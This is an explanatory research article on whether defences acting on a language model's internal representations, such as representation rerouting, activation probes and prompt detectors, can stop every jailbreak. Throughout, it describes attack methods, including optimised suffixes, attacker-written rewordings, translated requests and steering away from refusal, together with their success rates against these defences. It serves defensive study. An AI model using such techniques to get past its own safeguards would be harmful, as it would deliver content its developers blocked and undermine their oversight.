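# Can defences that act on a language model's internal representations stop every kind of jailbreak? The claim and how to test it

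## Background: jailbreaks, internal representations and the origin of the claim

A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. It can be a string of odd characters added to a request, a fictional frame around it, a translation, or a conversation that gradually moves towards the forbidden subject. Developers have mostly responded with defences that work on text, training the model to decline harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Other defences act on the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Proponents argue that the representation behind a harmful output is the same whichever attack elicited it, so one defence acting on that representation should stop all attacks, including those nobody has thought of yet. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) stated this argument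 most plainly in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*.

### Refusal training

A language model is first trained to predict text in a collection so large that it includes a good deal of dangerous material. In refusal training, which comes later, developers collect harmful and harmless requests and adjust the model's parameters so that it is likely to refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones helpfully. Some methods train the model to imitate sample answers, and others reward answers that human or automated raters prefer. Both kinds change the circumstances in which the model will produce the dangerous material, but neither is designed to delete it. Someone writing a jailbreak looks for circumstances that the training missed.

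The success of jailbreaks is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful output. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a standard test bed for attacks and defences, computes ASR by having a classifier judge each of the model's replies. Refusal training alone does not reliably prevent harmful outputs. When Zou and colleagues gave two refusal-trained models plainly worded harmful requests, without any attack, Mistral 7B Instruct complied with 57.8% of them and Llama 3 8B Instruct with 12.4%. One automated attack raised the Llama figure to 44.5%. Refusal-trained models also turn down some harmless requests, an error known as over-refusal, so developers cannot solve the problem simply by training for more refusals.

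### Layers, positions and directions

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a position in the sequence, and at every layer the model computes one vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, for each position. That vector is the representation at that layer and position. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step from one layer to the next as

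$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

where $h_t^{l}$ is the representation of token $x_t$ at layer $l$. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term comes from a small network that works on each position by itself. Because of the attention term, the vector at the last token of a request can carry information about the whole request.

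Researchers often read such vectors by comparing averages. They record the representations of many harmful and many harmless requests at the same layer and position, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v^{l} = \mu^{l}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{l}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result is a direction in activation space that points from harmless requests towards harmful ones. As an invented example, suppose representations had only two entries, and harmful requests averaged (4, 1) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). The harmfulness direction would be the difference, (3, 0). If a question about how to kill the lights in one's room had the representation (1.5, 2), it would be closer in angle to the harmless average. Adding the direction would give (4.5, 2), which is closer in angle to the harmful average.

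Zhao and colleagues did the same with real vectors in three open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it normally answered no. When they added the harmfulness direction to the model's representations, it began to answer yes. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the representations changed the model's judgement.

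They also extracted a refusal direction at a later position, the last of the formatting tokens that a chat system inserts between the user's request and the model's reply. Adding this direction generally left the answer at no, although it produced refusals on ordinary harmless requests. On Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of around 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Much of the refusal seems to form at these formatting tokens. Llama 3 refused 96.0% of a set of harmful requests with the tokens in place and 58.9% without them.

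If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, an attack can disable the refusal and leave the representation of harmfulness intact. Zhao and colleagues found cases of this with optimised suffixes and with jailbreak templates. The main reason to look for a defence inside the model is that this representation can survive an attack. However, persuasive rewordings sometimes weakened it too, so a defence that relies on it may not stop every attack. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors built on internal signals, cautiously suggests that such signals may keep information about malicious intent after an attacker has changed the wording of the prompt.

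### Adversarial training and the case of R2D2

The older way to deal with a new attack is adversarial training, which comes from image classification. Developers generate attacks against the model, train it to refuse them, and then generate new attacks against the changed model. For language models, the stronger automated attacks need a lot of computation for each prompt, so some researchers instead use a fixed list of harmful prompts that doesn't adapt to the model during training. A more serious problem is that the model learns only from the attacks its developers already have.

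R2D2 is a clear example of the effect. Mazeika and colleagues built it by training a Mistral 7B model against one attack, GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a meaningless-looking suffix that makes compliance likely. The resulting model was the most robust of its time against GCG. Zou and colleagues then tested it against a range of other attacks, including TAP-T, in which a language model writes and revises natural-sounding versions of the request against one target and the attacker reuses the successful ones on another. The figures below are from their tests. RR is representation rerouting, their method for training a model to push its representations of harmful text away from their original direction.

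| | Mistral 7B Instruct, refusal training only | R2D2 (trained against GCG) | Mistral 7B Instruct with RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, no attack | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| ASR, GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| ASR, TAP-T | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| ASR, average of ten settings | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
| Refusals of harmless real-world requests | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% |
| MT-Bench (conversation quality, out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

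The two attacks were about equally strong against the ordinary Mistral model. Against R2D2, one rarely succeeded, while the other still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. R2D2 also complied more often with bare harmful requests (16.5%) than with requests carrying a GCG suffix (7.8%). This would be expected if the training had partly taught the model to refuse because of the suffix itself, though these figures alone can't establish this. R2D2 did better than the model with RR on the attack it was trained against, so adversarial training does work when developers have correctly guessed the attack.

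The comparison between the columns is weaker than it looks because, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge, R2D2 had only supervised fine-tuning and did not start from the Instruct model used in the columns on either side. That difference may explain some of the gap in conversation quality and perhaps some of the gap in robustness. The contrast between GCG and TAP-T within R2D2 does not depend on it.

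Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers should train against several different attacks. This helps only to the extent that a new attack resembles one used in training. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes training-based defences as needing continual updates as jailbreak strategies evolve. *TERM* (2026), which proposes its own defence, still lists generalisation across attack families (groups of attacks that work by the same means) as a central challenge.

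### The claim of June 2024

Zou and colleagues proposed a way out of this race with circuit breakers, which interrupt the model as it begins to produce harmful text. They justify the approach in one sentence of their introduction, arguing that the representation a model uses to generate a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it", and that the approach is therefore "attack-agnostic".

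They compare circuit breakers with the two established kinds of defence, using terms from safety engineering. Input filters reduce a model's *exposure* to attacks. Adversarial training removes particular *vulnerabilities*. Circuit breakers are supposed to remove the *hazard*, which is the model's ability to produce the harmful output. A developer who patches vulnerabilities has to find all of them, because an attacker needs only one. Removing the ability would stop an attack regardless of how the attacker got past the model's refusal.

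Two further arguments support the idea. First, a model writes its answer one token at a time, so an attacker has to keep control over many steps, and the defence can act at each one. Second, developers need only a well-defined set of outputs that the model should not produce, which Zou and colleagues consider more manageable than a list of every input that might cause harm. But even if the defence works regardless of the type of attack, it still depends on which harms the training data covers. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on single categories of harm, robustness in another category depended largely on how close it was to the training data, and training on cybercrime alone transferred less well than training on a broad category such as illegal activities.

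The claim also concerns a different representation from the one in the example of the lights. Zhao and colleagues measured how a model represents a request before it answers, whereas Zou and colleagues meant the representations at work while the model produces a harmful answer. An attack could disguise the request completely and, on their account, still trigger the defence once the harmful text began. This makes their version harder to evade than a detector that examines only the prompt. Because the two representations differ, evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

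The evidence they offered was mostly indirect. They trained two models with RR, without using any of the test attacks to produce training examples, and reported that compliance with harmful requests fell by an average of 87% for Mistral and 90% for Llama 3, with a loss of less than 1% on tests of general ability. Mistral still complied with 9.8% of harmful requests on average. Reductions this large would be expected if the representation were the same under every attack, but they could also occur if the attacks led to several different representations and the training happened to cover most of them.

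Zou and colleagues made a narrower claim than the word "attack-agnostic" suggests. They restricted it to attackers who want "generically harmful" information, by which they mean content the model should never produce. The claim excludes attacks that make an image classifier mistake one object for another, because no label is harmful in itself. They also limited their conclusion about robustness to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and the model replies, so it does not cover jailbreaks that proceed gradually over many messages.

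### Jailbreaks as a matter of policy

The question became practically important in 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on it and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a PBS interview by Sy and Hudgins, a Wall Street Journal reporter said officials feared that prompts could get around the safeguards against cyberattacks and other misuse. He added that many security experts thought the order was an overreaction. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland for Bloomberg, reported that the key had been easing White House concerns about bad actors getting around the guardrails.

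In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it suspected that perfect jailbreak resistance was not currently possible for any provider. If the 2024 claim held without qualification, that suspicion would be too pessimistic, at least for the content the claim covers. Anthropic's response to the reported bypass was closer to patching. It trained a new classifier that, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases but flags more benign coding requests than before. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of the four criteria in the draft Anthropic published in July is breadth, the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the same technique works.

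The bypass that brought jailbreaks to the White House's attention consisted, according to Anthropic, of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Defenders do that every day, and whether the answer does harm depends largely on who receives it. Such an answer is hard to classify as content the model should never produce, so a defence that fully succeeded on Zou and colleagues' terms might still not have stopped this bypass.

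## How defences act on internal representations

Representation rerouting is one of several defences that act on a model's internal representations. Some change the model's parameters during training and need nothing extra afterwards. Others leave the parameters alone and monitor the representations while the model runs, and a few alter the representations during the run. Developers have to fit all of these defences to data first, and the claim that a defence works against any attack depends heavily on whether those data include jailbreaks. If a defence fitted to role-play prompts stops such prompts, that is little evidence about other attacks.

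### Representation rerouting

Rerouting (RR) starts with two copies of the same model. One copy stays frozen. The other gets LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to its layers, and training changes only these matrices. Both copies process the same text, and the training compares their representations at layers 10 and 20.

The text comes from a circuit-breaker set of harmful material and a retain set of material on which the model should behave as before. Zou and colleagues filled the retain set with ordinary instructional conversations and XSTest, a dataset for testing over-refusal. For Llama 3 they added examples of correct refusals, so that training would not damage the model's existing refusals. Leaving these examples out made the model more robust but less capable.

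On text from the circuit-breaker set, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{orig}},\, h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

where $h_{\text{orig}}$ is the frozen model's representation, $h_{\text{new}}$ is the changed model's, and ReLU turns any negative number into zero. Suppose the frozen model represents a harmful passage as (3, 4). If the changed model represents it as (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), so the loss is 0.96. If training turns the vector to (−4, 3), the cosine is (−12 + 12)/25 and the loss is 0. Without the ReLU, training would continue past this point towards (−3, −4), where the cosine is −1. That vector would lie on the same line as the original, whereas a perpendicular one has no component along it.

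On the retain set, the loss is the ordinary (L2) distance between the two representations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert_2$$

Here the same quarter turn from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) would give a loss of about 7.07, and even the small shift to (4, 3) would give 1.41. Together, the two losses favour adapters that turn the representations of harmful text and leave those of harmless text unchanged.

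The balance between the losses shifts during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is $c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r$, with

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}$$

For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and trained for 150 steps. The weights on the two losses therefore start at 10 for the harmful text and 0 for the retain set, reach 7.5 and 2.5 at step 75, and end at 5 and 5. If the losses at step 75 were 0.2 and 0.4, the total loss would be 7.5 × 0.2 + 2.5 × 0.4 = 2.5. The procedure took 20 minutes on one A100 processor.

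A model trained with RR can still refuse requests, but RR adds no separate check for harm and no refusal message. When the model processes text like that in the circuit-breaker set, its later layers receive representations unlike those they normally work with, and the output often degenerates into nonsense. Zou and colleagues tracked this by giving the model the opening of a harmful answer and letting it continue. In Llama 3, the representations from layer 10 onwards diverged from those of the original model before Llama 3 had generated any words itself. In one example with Mistral, where a key word was disguised, the change came only after the model had started writing. These few examples show that the defence can act at different moments.

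RMU, an earlier method for removing dangerous knowledge, pushes representations towards a fixed random vector rather than a perpendicular target. With Llama 3, this training failed to converge. With Mistral, it led to a lower average attack success rate over six attack settings than the cosine loss did (2.8% against 7.0%), but also a lower conversation quality score (7.1 against 7.5 out of 10). Zou and colleagues preferred the cosine loss for its balance between robustness and capability.

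### Whether rerouting trains on attacks

Zou and colleagues produced the harmful text for the circuit-breaker paper by giving an uncensored language model some examples and a wide range of categories, and having it write short harmful requests with harmful answers. They planned to test on HarmBench, so they discarded anything whose wording was too close to its standard list of harmful behaviours. They do not mention jailbreak prompts when describing this process in the paper's appendix.

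Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so training on text that included such a request might act on the representations of refusal and miss those of a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the request from some examples and kept only the answer. Adding such examples to the circuit-breaker set appears to have reduced average ASR from 5.8% to 2.5% in a separate experiment. The paper describes the material added in that experiment as "requests that bypass refusal mechanisms", which could mean jailbreak prompts. However, answers without requests are the likelier reading, because Zou and colleagues introduce the deletion of requests as their way of getting past refusal and refer to the same experiment for the results.

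*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) classes circuit breakers as training against existing attacks and describes the method as generating adversarial examples for training. This does not match the original account, in which RR learns from harmful content and not from jailbreaks.

Zou and colleagues chose the training procedure's settings by testing them on ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. This is a much weaker influence than training on the prompts, but an attack family used to choose the settings is not strictly held out.

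Where an example contained both a request and an answer, Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the tokens of both. RR may therefore react partly to harmful requests as well as to harmful answers. Many jailbreaks leave the request readable, so some of RR's success against them could come from its reaction to the request. The average ASR figures cannot separate the two effects, and only the reaction to harmful answers supports the argument that the attack does not matter.

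### Probes on the reply

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's representations. Zou and colleagues compared RR with probes trained on the same two collections of text, which makes this a useful comparison between changing representations and only reading them. The probes took one vector for each token of the reply, from layer 16 in Mistral and from the final layer in Llama 3. One probe was linear, so it computed a weighted sum of the vector's entries. The other was a small neural network with layers of 64 and 32 units.

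The probe scores each token as the model writes. If any token's score exceeds the threshold, the system stops the reply and substitutes a refusal. Checking every token gives the defence many chances to interrupt a harmless answer. Suppose each token of a harmless 200-token reply had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The system would then interrupt about 18% of such replies. The threshold therefore has to be based on the false-alarm rate for whole replies. Zou and colleagues set it so that the probes and RR refused about the same share of 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

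| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Refusal training only | Linear probe | Small neural probe | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| ASR, no attack | 12.4% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| ASR, human-written jailbreaks | 8.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| ASR, TAP-T | 17.4% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| ASR, GCG | 44.5% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| ASR, optimised input vectors | 80.4% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
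| ASR, average | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

RR did better than either probe in every setting on Llama 3. On Mistral the averages were closer (19.0% with the linear probe, 14.3% with the neural probe and 11.2% with RR), and the neural probe beat RR in two of the five settings. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the attackers did not know to evade them. RR is part of the model's parameters, so an attack that uses the model's gradients automatically accounts for it.

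The table also allows a rough check of the claim. A probe leaves the model unchanged, so the fall in ASR shows what share of the otherwise harmful replies it stopped (its interception rate). For the linear probe, this rate was about 47% with no attack, 52% with TAP-T, 74% with GCG and 80% with human-written jailbreaks. If harmful replies had the same representation whatever elicited them, the rate should be about equal across attacks. The differences don't refute the claim, because each attack succeeds on a different mixture of requests, and some forms of harm may be easier to detect with a probe. But they do suggest that a single average hides important variation between attacks.

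### Detectors that read the prompt

Other detectors score a prompt before the model writes anything. They can block the prompt before any harmful text exists, usually after a single pass through the model. But because they have no answer to examine, they have to rely on traces of the request or of the model's tendency to refuse it.

The simplest such defence is a linear probe on the model's representation of the prompt. *Beyond AUROC* trains one on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, excluding all test attacks, and chooses the layer by cross-validation on the same prompts. Such a probe learns the difference between plainly worded harmless and malicious requests. Whether it detects a disguised malicious request depends on how much of that difference remains in the representation.

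Many detectors need examples of jailbreaks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine earlier detectors that analyse hidden features and marks six as needing such examples. The paper's own detector, MTK, needs none.

**MTK.** The defender first collects 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, called anchors, and records the representation of each prompt's last token at every layer. A quarter of the harmless anchors contain dangerous-sounding words, which should reduce false alarms on similar requests. For a new prompt, the detector ranks all 1,600 anchors at each layer by their distance from it. It then takes the ten nearest harmless anchors and averages their positions in the ranking. *Beyond AUROC* gives an equivalent formula for the rank at layer $\ell$:

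$$r_\ell = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

where $k$ is the number of harmless anchors used and $m_j$ is the number of malicious anchors closer than the $j$-th of them. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the nearest anchors, in order, are harmless, malicious, malicious and harmless. The harmless ones are in positions 1 and 4, which average 2.5. The formula gives the same result, 1.5 + (0 + 2)/2. With ten harmless anchors, the lowest possible value is 5.5, when no malicious anchor comes between them.

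This gives one number per layer, and Zhang and colleagues treat the sequence as the prompt's trajectory. They expect a harmless prompt to stay near harmless anchors throughout. A jailbreak contains a malicious request inside a wrapper. In their examples, the jailbreak prompt is often closest to malicious anchors in the middle layers and moves towards harmless ones in later layers. To detect this, they train an isolation forest, an algorithm that scores how unusual a set of numbers is, on harmless trajectories only. The defender sets the threshold for flagging a prompt by choosing an acceptable false positive rate.

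MTK uses no jailbreak prompts, but its malicious anchors determine the ranks. In the released version, 100 of these anchors come from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues also used to generate their test jailbreaks. A test jailbreak may therefore resemble an anchor in subject even though the attack is new. *Beyond AUROC* found that changing the anchors can change which attack families the detector catches.

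*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients instead of the representations themselves. A gradient shows how each parameter would have to change to make a given output more likely. GradSafe adds the reply "Sure" to the prompt and computes the gradient for that reply. The idea is that agreeing to an unsafe request conflicts with the model's safety training, so making the model agree requires similar changes in certain parameters whatever the request.

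Xie and colleagues found those parameters in Llama 2 by comparing gradients from two safe and two unsafe prompts. They divided the model's parameter matrices into about 2.5 million rows and columns and kept about 200,000 in which the unsafe gradients resembled each other far more than they resembled the safe ones. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradients and the stored unsafe ones, and the detector flags any prompt that scores above 0.25. One of the two unsafe prompts was itself a jailbreak, an extended version of a public template.

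GradSafe's signal depends strongly on refusal training. On XSTest, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.936 using Llama 2 with safety training and 0.574 using the version without it. A random ranking of these prompts would score 0.44. This suggests that GradSafe responds mainly to a conflict with the model's tendency to refuse, and less to harmful knowledge itself.

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) look for the refusal more directly in *HiddenDetect*. Their detector was designed for models that accept both images and text, but it also works on text alone. They collected words that are common in the model's refusals, such as "sorry", and built a vector over the whole vocabulary with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for the rest. At each layer, the detector converts the representation of the last prompt token into a score for every word in the vocabulary, using the matrix the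 model normally uses to choose its next word. It then computes the cosine between these scores and the refusal vector, which in effect measures how close the model would be to refusing if it had to answer from that layer.

The detector combines the cosines over a range of layers and flags a prompt if the total is high enough. Jiang and colleagues chose the range by comparing six safe and six unsafe prompts and keeping the layers where the gap between the two groups was larger than at the final layer. Several of the unsafe prompts use jailbreak techniques, including role play and putting part of the request inside an image. The test sets also contain requests placed in images, so that technique was not held out.

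Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal and delayed it to later layers. A detector that reads several layers can catch a signal that no longer controls the final answer, but it would have little to measure if an attack weakened the signal at every layer.

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) bases its detector on two directions, called concepts. The toxic concept separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the jailbreak concept separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. To find each direction, the method pairs prompts from the two groups, subtracts one last-token representation from the other, and uses singular value decomposition to extract the direction that accounts for most of the differences.

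JBShield can take its toxic and jailbreak concepts from different layers. For the toxic concept, it uses the layer where harmful and harmless prompts are least similar, and it chooses a jailbreak layer and direction separately for each attack family (Derya and Sunar, 2026, *Revisiting JBShield*). It counts a prompt as a jailbreak only if both concepts exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should activate only the toxic concept, so JBShield relies on the model's ordinary refusal to handle it.

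JBShield needs example jailbreak prompts for calibration, though only 30. Derya and Sunar point out that using a separate jailbreak layer for each attack family assumes the defender knows which family a new prompt belongs to. An attack that gets the model to comply in an unfamiliar way might activate the toxic concept without activating any of the stored jailbreak concepts, and the rule would then let it through. Requiring both signals probably reduces false alarms, but it also gives an attacker two ways to avoid detection.

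### Steering towards refusal

Steering changes a model's representations while it runs, but not its parameters. To steer towards refusal, a defender adds a refusal direction at chosen layers. The defender can find this direction using harmful and harmless requests, without jailbreak examples. Derya and Sunar summarise a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction largely controls refusal in 13 chat models.

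Steering can make a model refuse harmless requests, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. A practical system therefore needs a detector to decide when to steer, and when the detector is wrong, the system will steer when it shouldn't or fail to steer when it should.

JBShield's second component works this way. Once the detector flags a prompt, the component strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept. In an invented two-number example, the representation is (2, 3), where the first number measures toxicity and the second measures the jailbreak concept. Adding 2 to the first and subtracting 2 from the second gives (4, 1). The model then writes its own reply from the altered representation, instead of the system inserting a fixed refusal. JBShield reports that average ASR fell from 61% to 2% over nine attacks and five models. Because the jailbreak direction is fitted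 separately for each attack family, this is evidence about attacks for which the defender has examples, but little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

Someone with access to the model can also steer it away from refusal. When Zou and colleagues used such an attack, the ordinary Llama 3 model gave harmful answers in 91.2% of cases and the model with RR in 8.7%. This is some of the more persuasive evidence for acting on harmful content itself, because a defence that only strengthens refusal offers much less protection once an attacker removes the refusal.

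### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training is adversarial training carried out inside the model. Instead of a prompt that makes the model comply, it searches for a change to the activations that has the same effect. In a simple form, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta, \delta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\delta$ is the change to its activations, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of that change. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model gives the harmful answer and low when it refuses.

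For a harmful request, each training step first finds the change to the activations at one or more layers, within a size limit, that pushes the model hardest towards the harmful answer. For example, if the activations were (3, 4) and the limit were 1, the procedure could move them to (4, 4) or (3, 3), but not to (5, 4). It then adjusts the parameters so that the model refuses despite the change. Training on harmless requests as well helps to keep the model useful.

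The training data consist of harmful requests paired with refusals and harmful answers, and need not include jailbreak prompts. Training creates its own attacks by changing the model's activations. It can protect against an unseen prompt if that prompt moves the activations in a way the training covered. It may not protect against a prompt that moves them much further than the training limit allowed, or that has its main effect at a layer the training did not target.

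This approach requires the effects of different attacks to fall within a range that training can cover, but it doesn't require every attack to lead to the same representation. Its assumption could therefore hold even if Zou and colleagues' failed. In testing, stopping an attack that optimises the vectors fed into the first layer would be weaker evidence of generalisation than stopping, say, a translated request, because the first attack is quite similar to the training procedure.

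### What each defence is keyed to

These defences depend on three different things. A detector that looks for harmful requests needs the model to represent a request as harmful even when an attacker has disguised it. A defence that relies on the refusal decision needs the model to have some inclination to refuse, which most jailbreaks try to suppress. A defence that targets harmful output needs neither, provided that harmful answers have a recognisable representation of their own. Only this last kind fits the original argument directly. RR fits it less cleanly than the probes on the reply do, because its training also covered request tokens.

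| Defence | Where it acts | What it does | Jailbreaks in its data | Keyed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | Layers 10 and 20, request and reply tokens | Disrupts the representations so that the output breaks down | None described in training; some used to choose settings | Harmful output, partly the request |
| Probe on the reply | One layer, every reply token | Stops the reply and substitutes a refusal | None described | Harmful output |
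| Linear probe on the prompt | One layer, before the reply | Flags the prompt | None | Request |
| MTK | Every layer, last prompt token | Flags an unusual sequence of ranks | None | Request |
| GradSafe | Gradients of selected parameters, with "Sure" as the reply | Flags the prompt | One of two unsafe references | Refusal decision |
| HiddenDetect | A range of layers, last prompt token | Flags the prompt | A few, used to choose layers | Refusal decision |
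| JBShield | A toxic layer and a jailbreak layer, last prompt token | Flags the prompt, then steers the model | 30 calibration prompts | Request and refusal decision |
| Steering with a refusal direction | Chosen layers while the model runs | Pushes the model towards refusing | None needed | Refusal decision |
| Latent adversarial training | Chosen layers during training | Teaches the model to refuse despite changed activations | No prompts needed; generates its own changes to activations | Refusal decision |

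## What "attack-agnostic" would have to mean

A developer who trains a defence without any jailbreak prompts could fairly call it attack-agnostic. Zou and colleagues meant something stronger by the term, because they expected their defence to work whatever the attack. At least four readings are possible:

1. *Attack-free construction.* The developers used no attack examples to train the defence, tune it or set its thresholds.
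2. *Held-out success.* The defence stops most harmful outputs from held-out attack families, meaning families that played no part in building it.
3. *Uniform interception.* Its interception rate is equally high for every attack family.
4. *Adaptive robustness.* Attacks rarely succeed even when the attackers know the defence and design their attacks against it.

The last three also need a limit on over-refusal, since a system that refused every request would satisfy all of them. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around an open model. Hardly any attacks got through the full stack, but its false-refusal rate was 83%.

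### What attack-free construction proves

Attack-free construction means only that developers built a defence without attack examples, and it implies none of the other three readings. One safeguard in the stack scored how unusual a prompt's tokens looked. Alotaibi and Ahmed set its threshold without attack examples, choosing a value that would block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. The safeguard blocked no harmful requests, whether they were plain, had an optimised suffix or were placed inside fluent framing text.

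A defence can also succeed on held-out families of attack if it was built using other families. For example, a defence trained on role-play prompts might also stop translated requests, which would still count as a held-out family. Using no attacks at all makes testing simpler because every family is then held out. RR falls slightly short of this because Zou and colleagues used ready-made attacks to choose its settings.

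Like several of the detectors described earlier, the one in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* is not attack-agnostic even on this first reading. It learns from labelled jailbreak prompts and was not tested on optimised attacks such as GCG. The paper suggests covering further attack families by adding prompts from them to the training data.

### Attack success and interception

The other three readings are easier to compare if we separate the strength of an attack from the effect of the defence. For an attack $a$,

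$$\mathrm{ASR}(a) = h(a) \times \bigl(1 - d(a)\bigr)$$

where $h$ is the rate at which the attack produces harmful outputs without the defence, and $d$ is the interception rate, the share of those outputs that the defence stops.

Suppose one attack has $h = 0.90$ and the defence intercepts 95% of its harmful outputs. The attack's ASR is 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%. A second attack has $h = 0.05$ and the defence intercepts only 10% of its harmful outputs, so its ASR is 0.05 × 0.90, also 4.5%. In 1,000 attempts with each attack, the defence would stop 855 of 900 harmful outputs from the first and 5 of 50 from the second. A table of ASRs would show the same result for both, although the defence stopped few of the second attack's harmful outputs.

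Zou and colleagues' results for translated requests show a similar pattern. The last column below is the fall in Mistral's ASR divided by its original ASR. This is only an apparent interception rate, because RR changes the model.

| Language of the request | ASR, original Mistral | ASR with RR | Apparent interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 50.7% | 6.6% | 87% |
| Mandarin | 50.7% | 7.4% | 85% |
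| Ukrainian | 50.7% | 9.1% | 82% |
| Guarani | 14.5% | 4.1% | 72% |
| Thai | 31.2% | 12.8% | 59% |
| Zulu | 6.6% | 3.7% | 44% |

Zulu has the lowest ASR with RR, but it also has the lowest apparent interception, so the low ASR doesn't show that the defence works best there. Mistral already gave few harmful replies in Zulu without the defence, perhaps because it handles the language poorly. The Zulu estimate is uncertain because it rests on those few replies, and a more capable model might produce many more of them.

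An interception rate also differs from the share of attack prompts that a detector flags. Zhang and colleagues, who built MTK, calculate the rate of successful and undetected attacks as ASR × (1 − TPR), where TPR is the true positive rate over all attack prompts. This works if the detector flags successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks would succeed and the detector flags only the other 50. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, but the true rate is 50% because all 50 successful attacks get through. The interception rate avoids this error because it counts only attempts that would have caused harm.

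The difference can be large in practice. A linear probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, which reads a middle layer of the open model Vicuna, flagged 89% of plain harmful requests. It reduced Vicuna's ASR on those requests from 7% with no defence to 3%, an interception rate of roughly 57%. The probe flagged 22% of requests with a fixed suffix and reduced ASR from 32% to 29%, an interception rate of about 9%.

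### Which readings imply which

If interception is high for every family, it is high for the held-out ones, so uniform interception implies held-out success. But a defence can succeed on held-out families without intercepting uniformly. For example, it could stop 95% of harmful outputs from one held-out family and 60% from another, which is most of the harmful outputs from both.

Adaptive robustness implies low ASR on existing families as well, because an attacker who knows the defence can still use an old attack. It does not imply uniform interception. If no attack may exceed an ASR of $\varepsilon$, the formula requires

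$$d(a) \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{h(a)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a defence needs an interception rate of at least 94% against an attack with $h = 0.90$, but it need not intercept anything from an attack with $h = 0.05$. A defence can therefore count as robust and still miss most harmful outputs from weak attacks.

Uniform interception would imply adaptive robustness only if "every family" included attacks that nobody has designed yet. A defence that intercepted 95% of harmful outputs under every possible attack would keep the attack success rate at or below 5% per attempt. But an attacker with 20 independent attempts could still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, so anyone claiming adaptive robustness has to state how many attempts the attacker gets.

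### Measuring interception when the defence changes the model

Measuring $d$ is fairly simple with a probe or a filter. The underlying model stays the same, so a tester can let it write a reply and check whether the defence would have stopped it. RR changes the model itself, so only the original model would write the harmful reply that RR supposedly prevented. The tester has to give the same prompt to both models and compare the results.

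Comparing their overall ASRs is not enough, because the changed model may produce harmful replies where the original did not. If $n$ is the rate at which this happens among the original model's harmless cases, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{new}} = h(1-d) + (1-h)\,n$$

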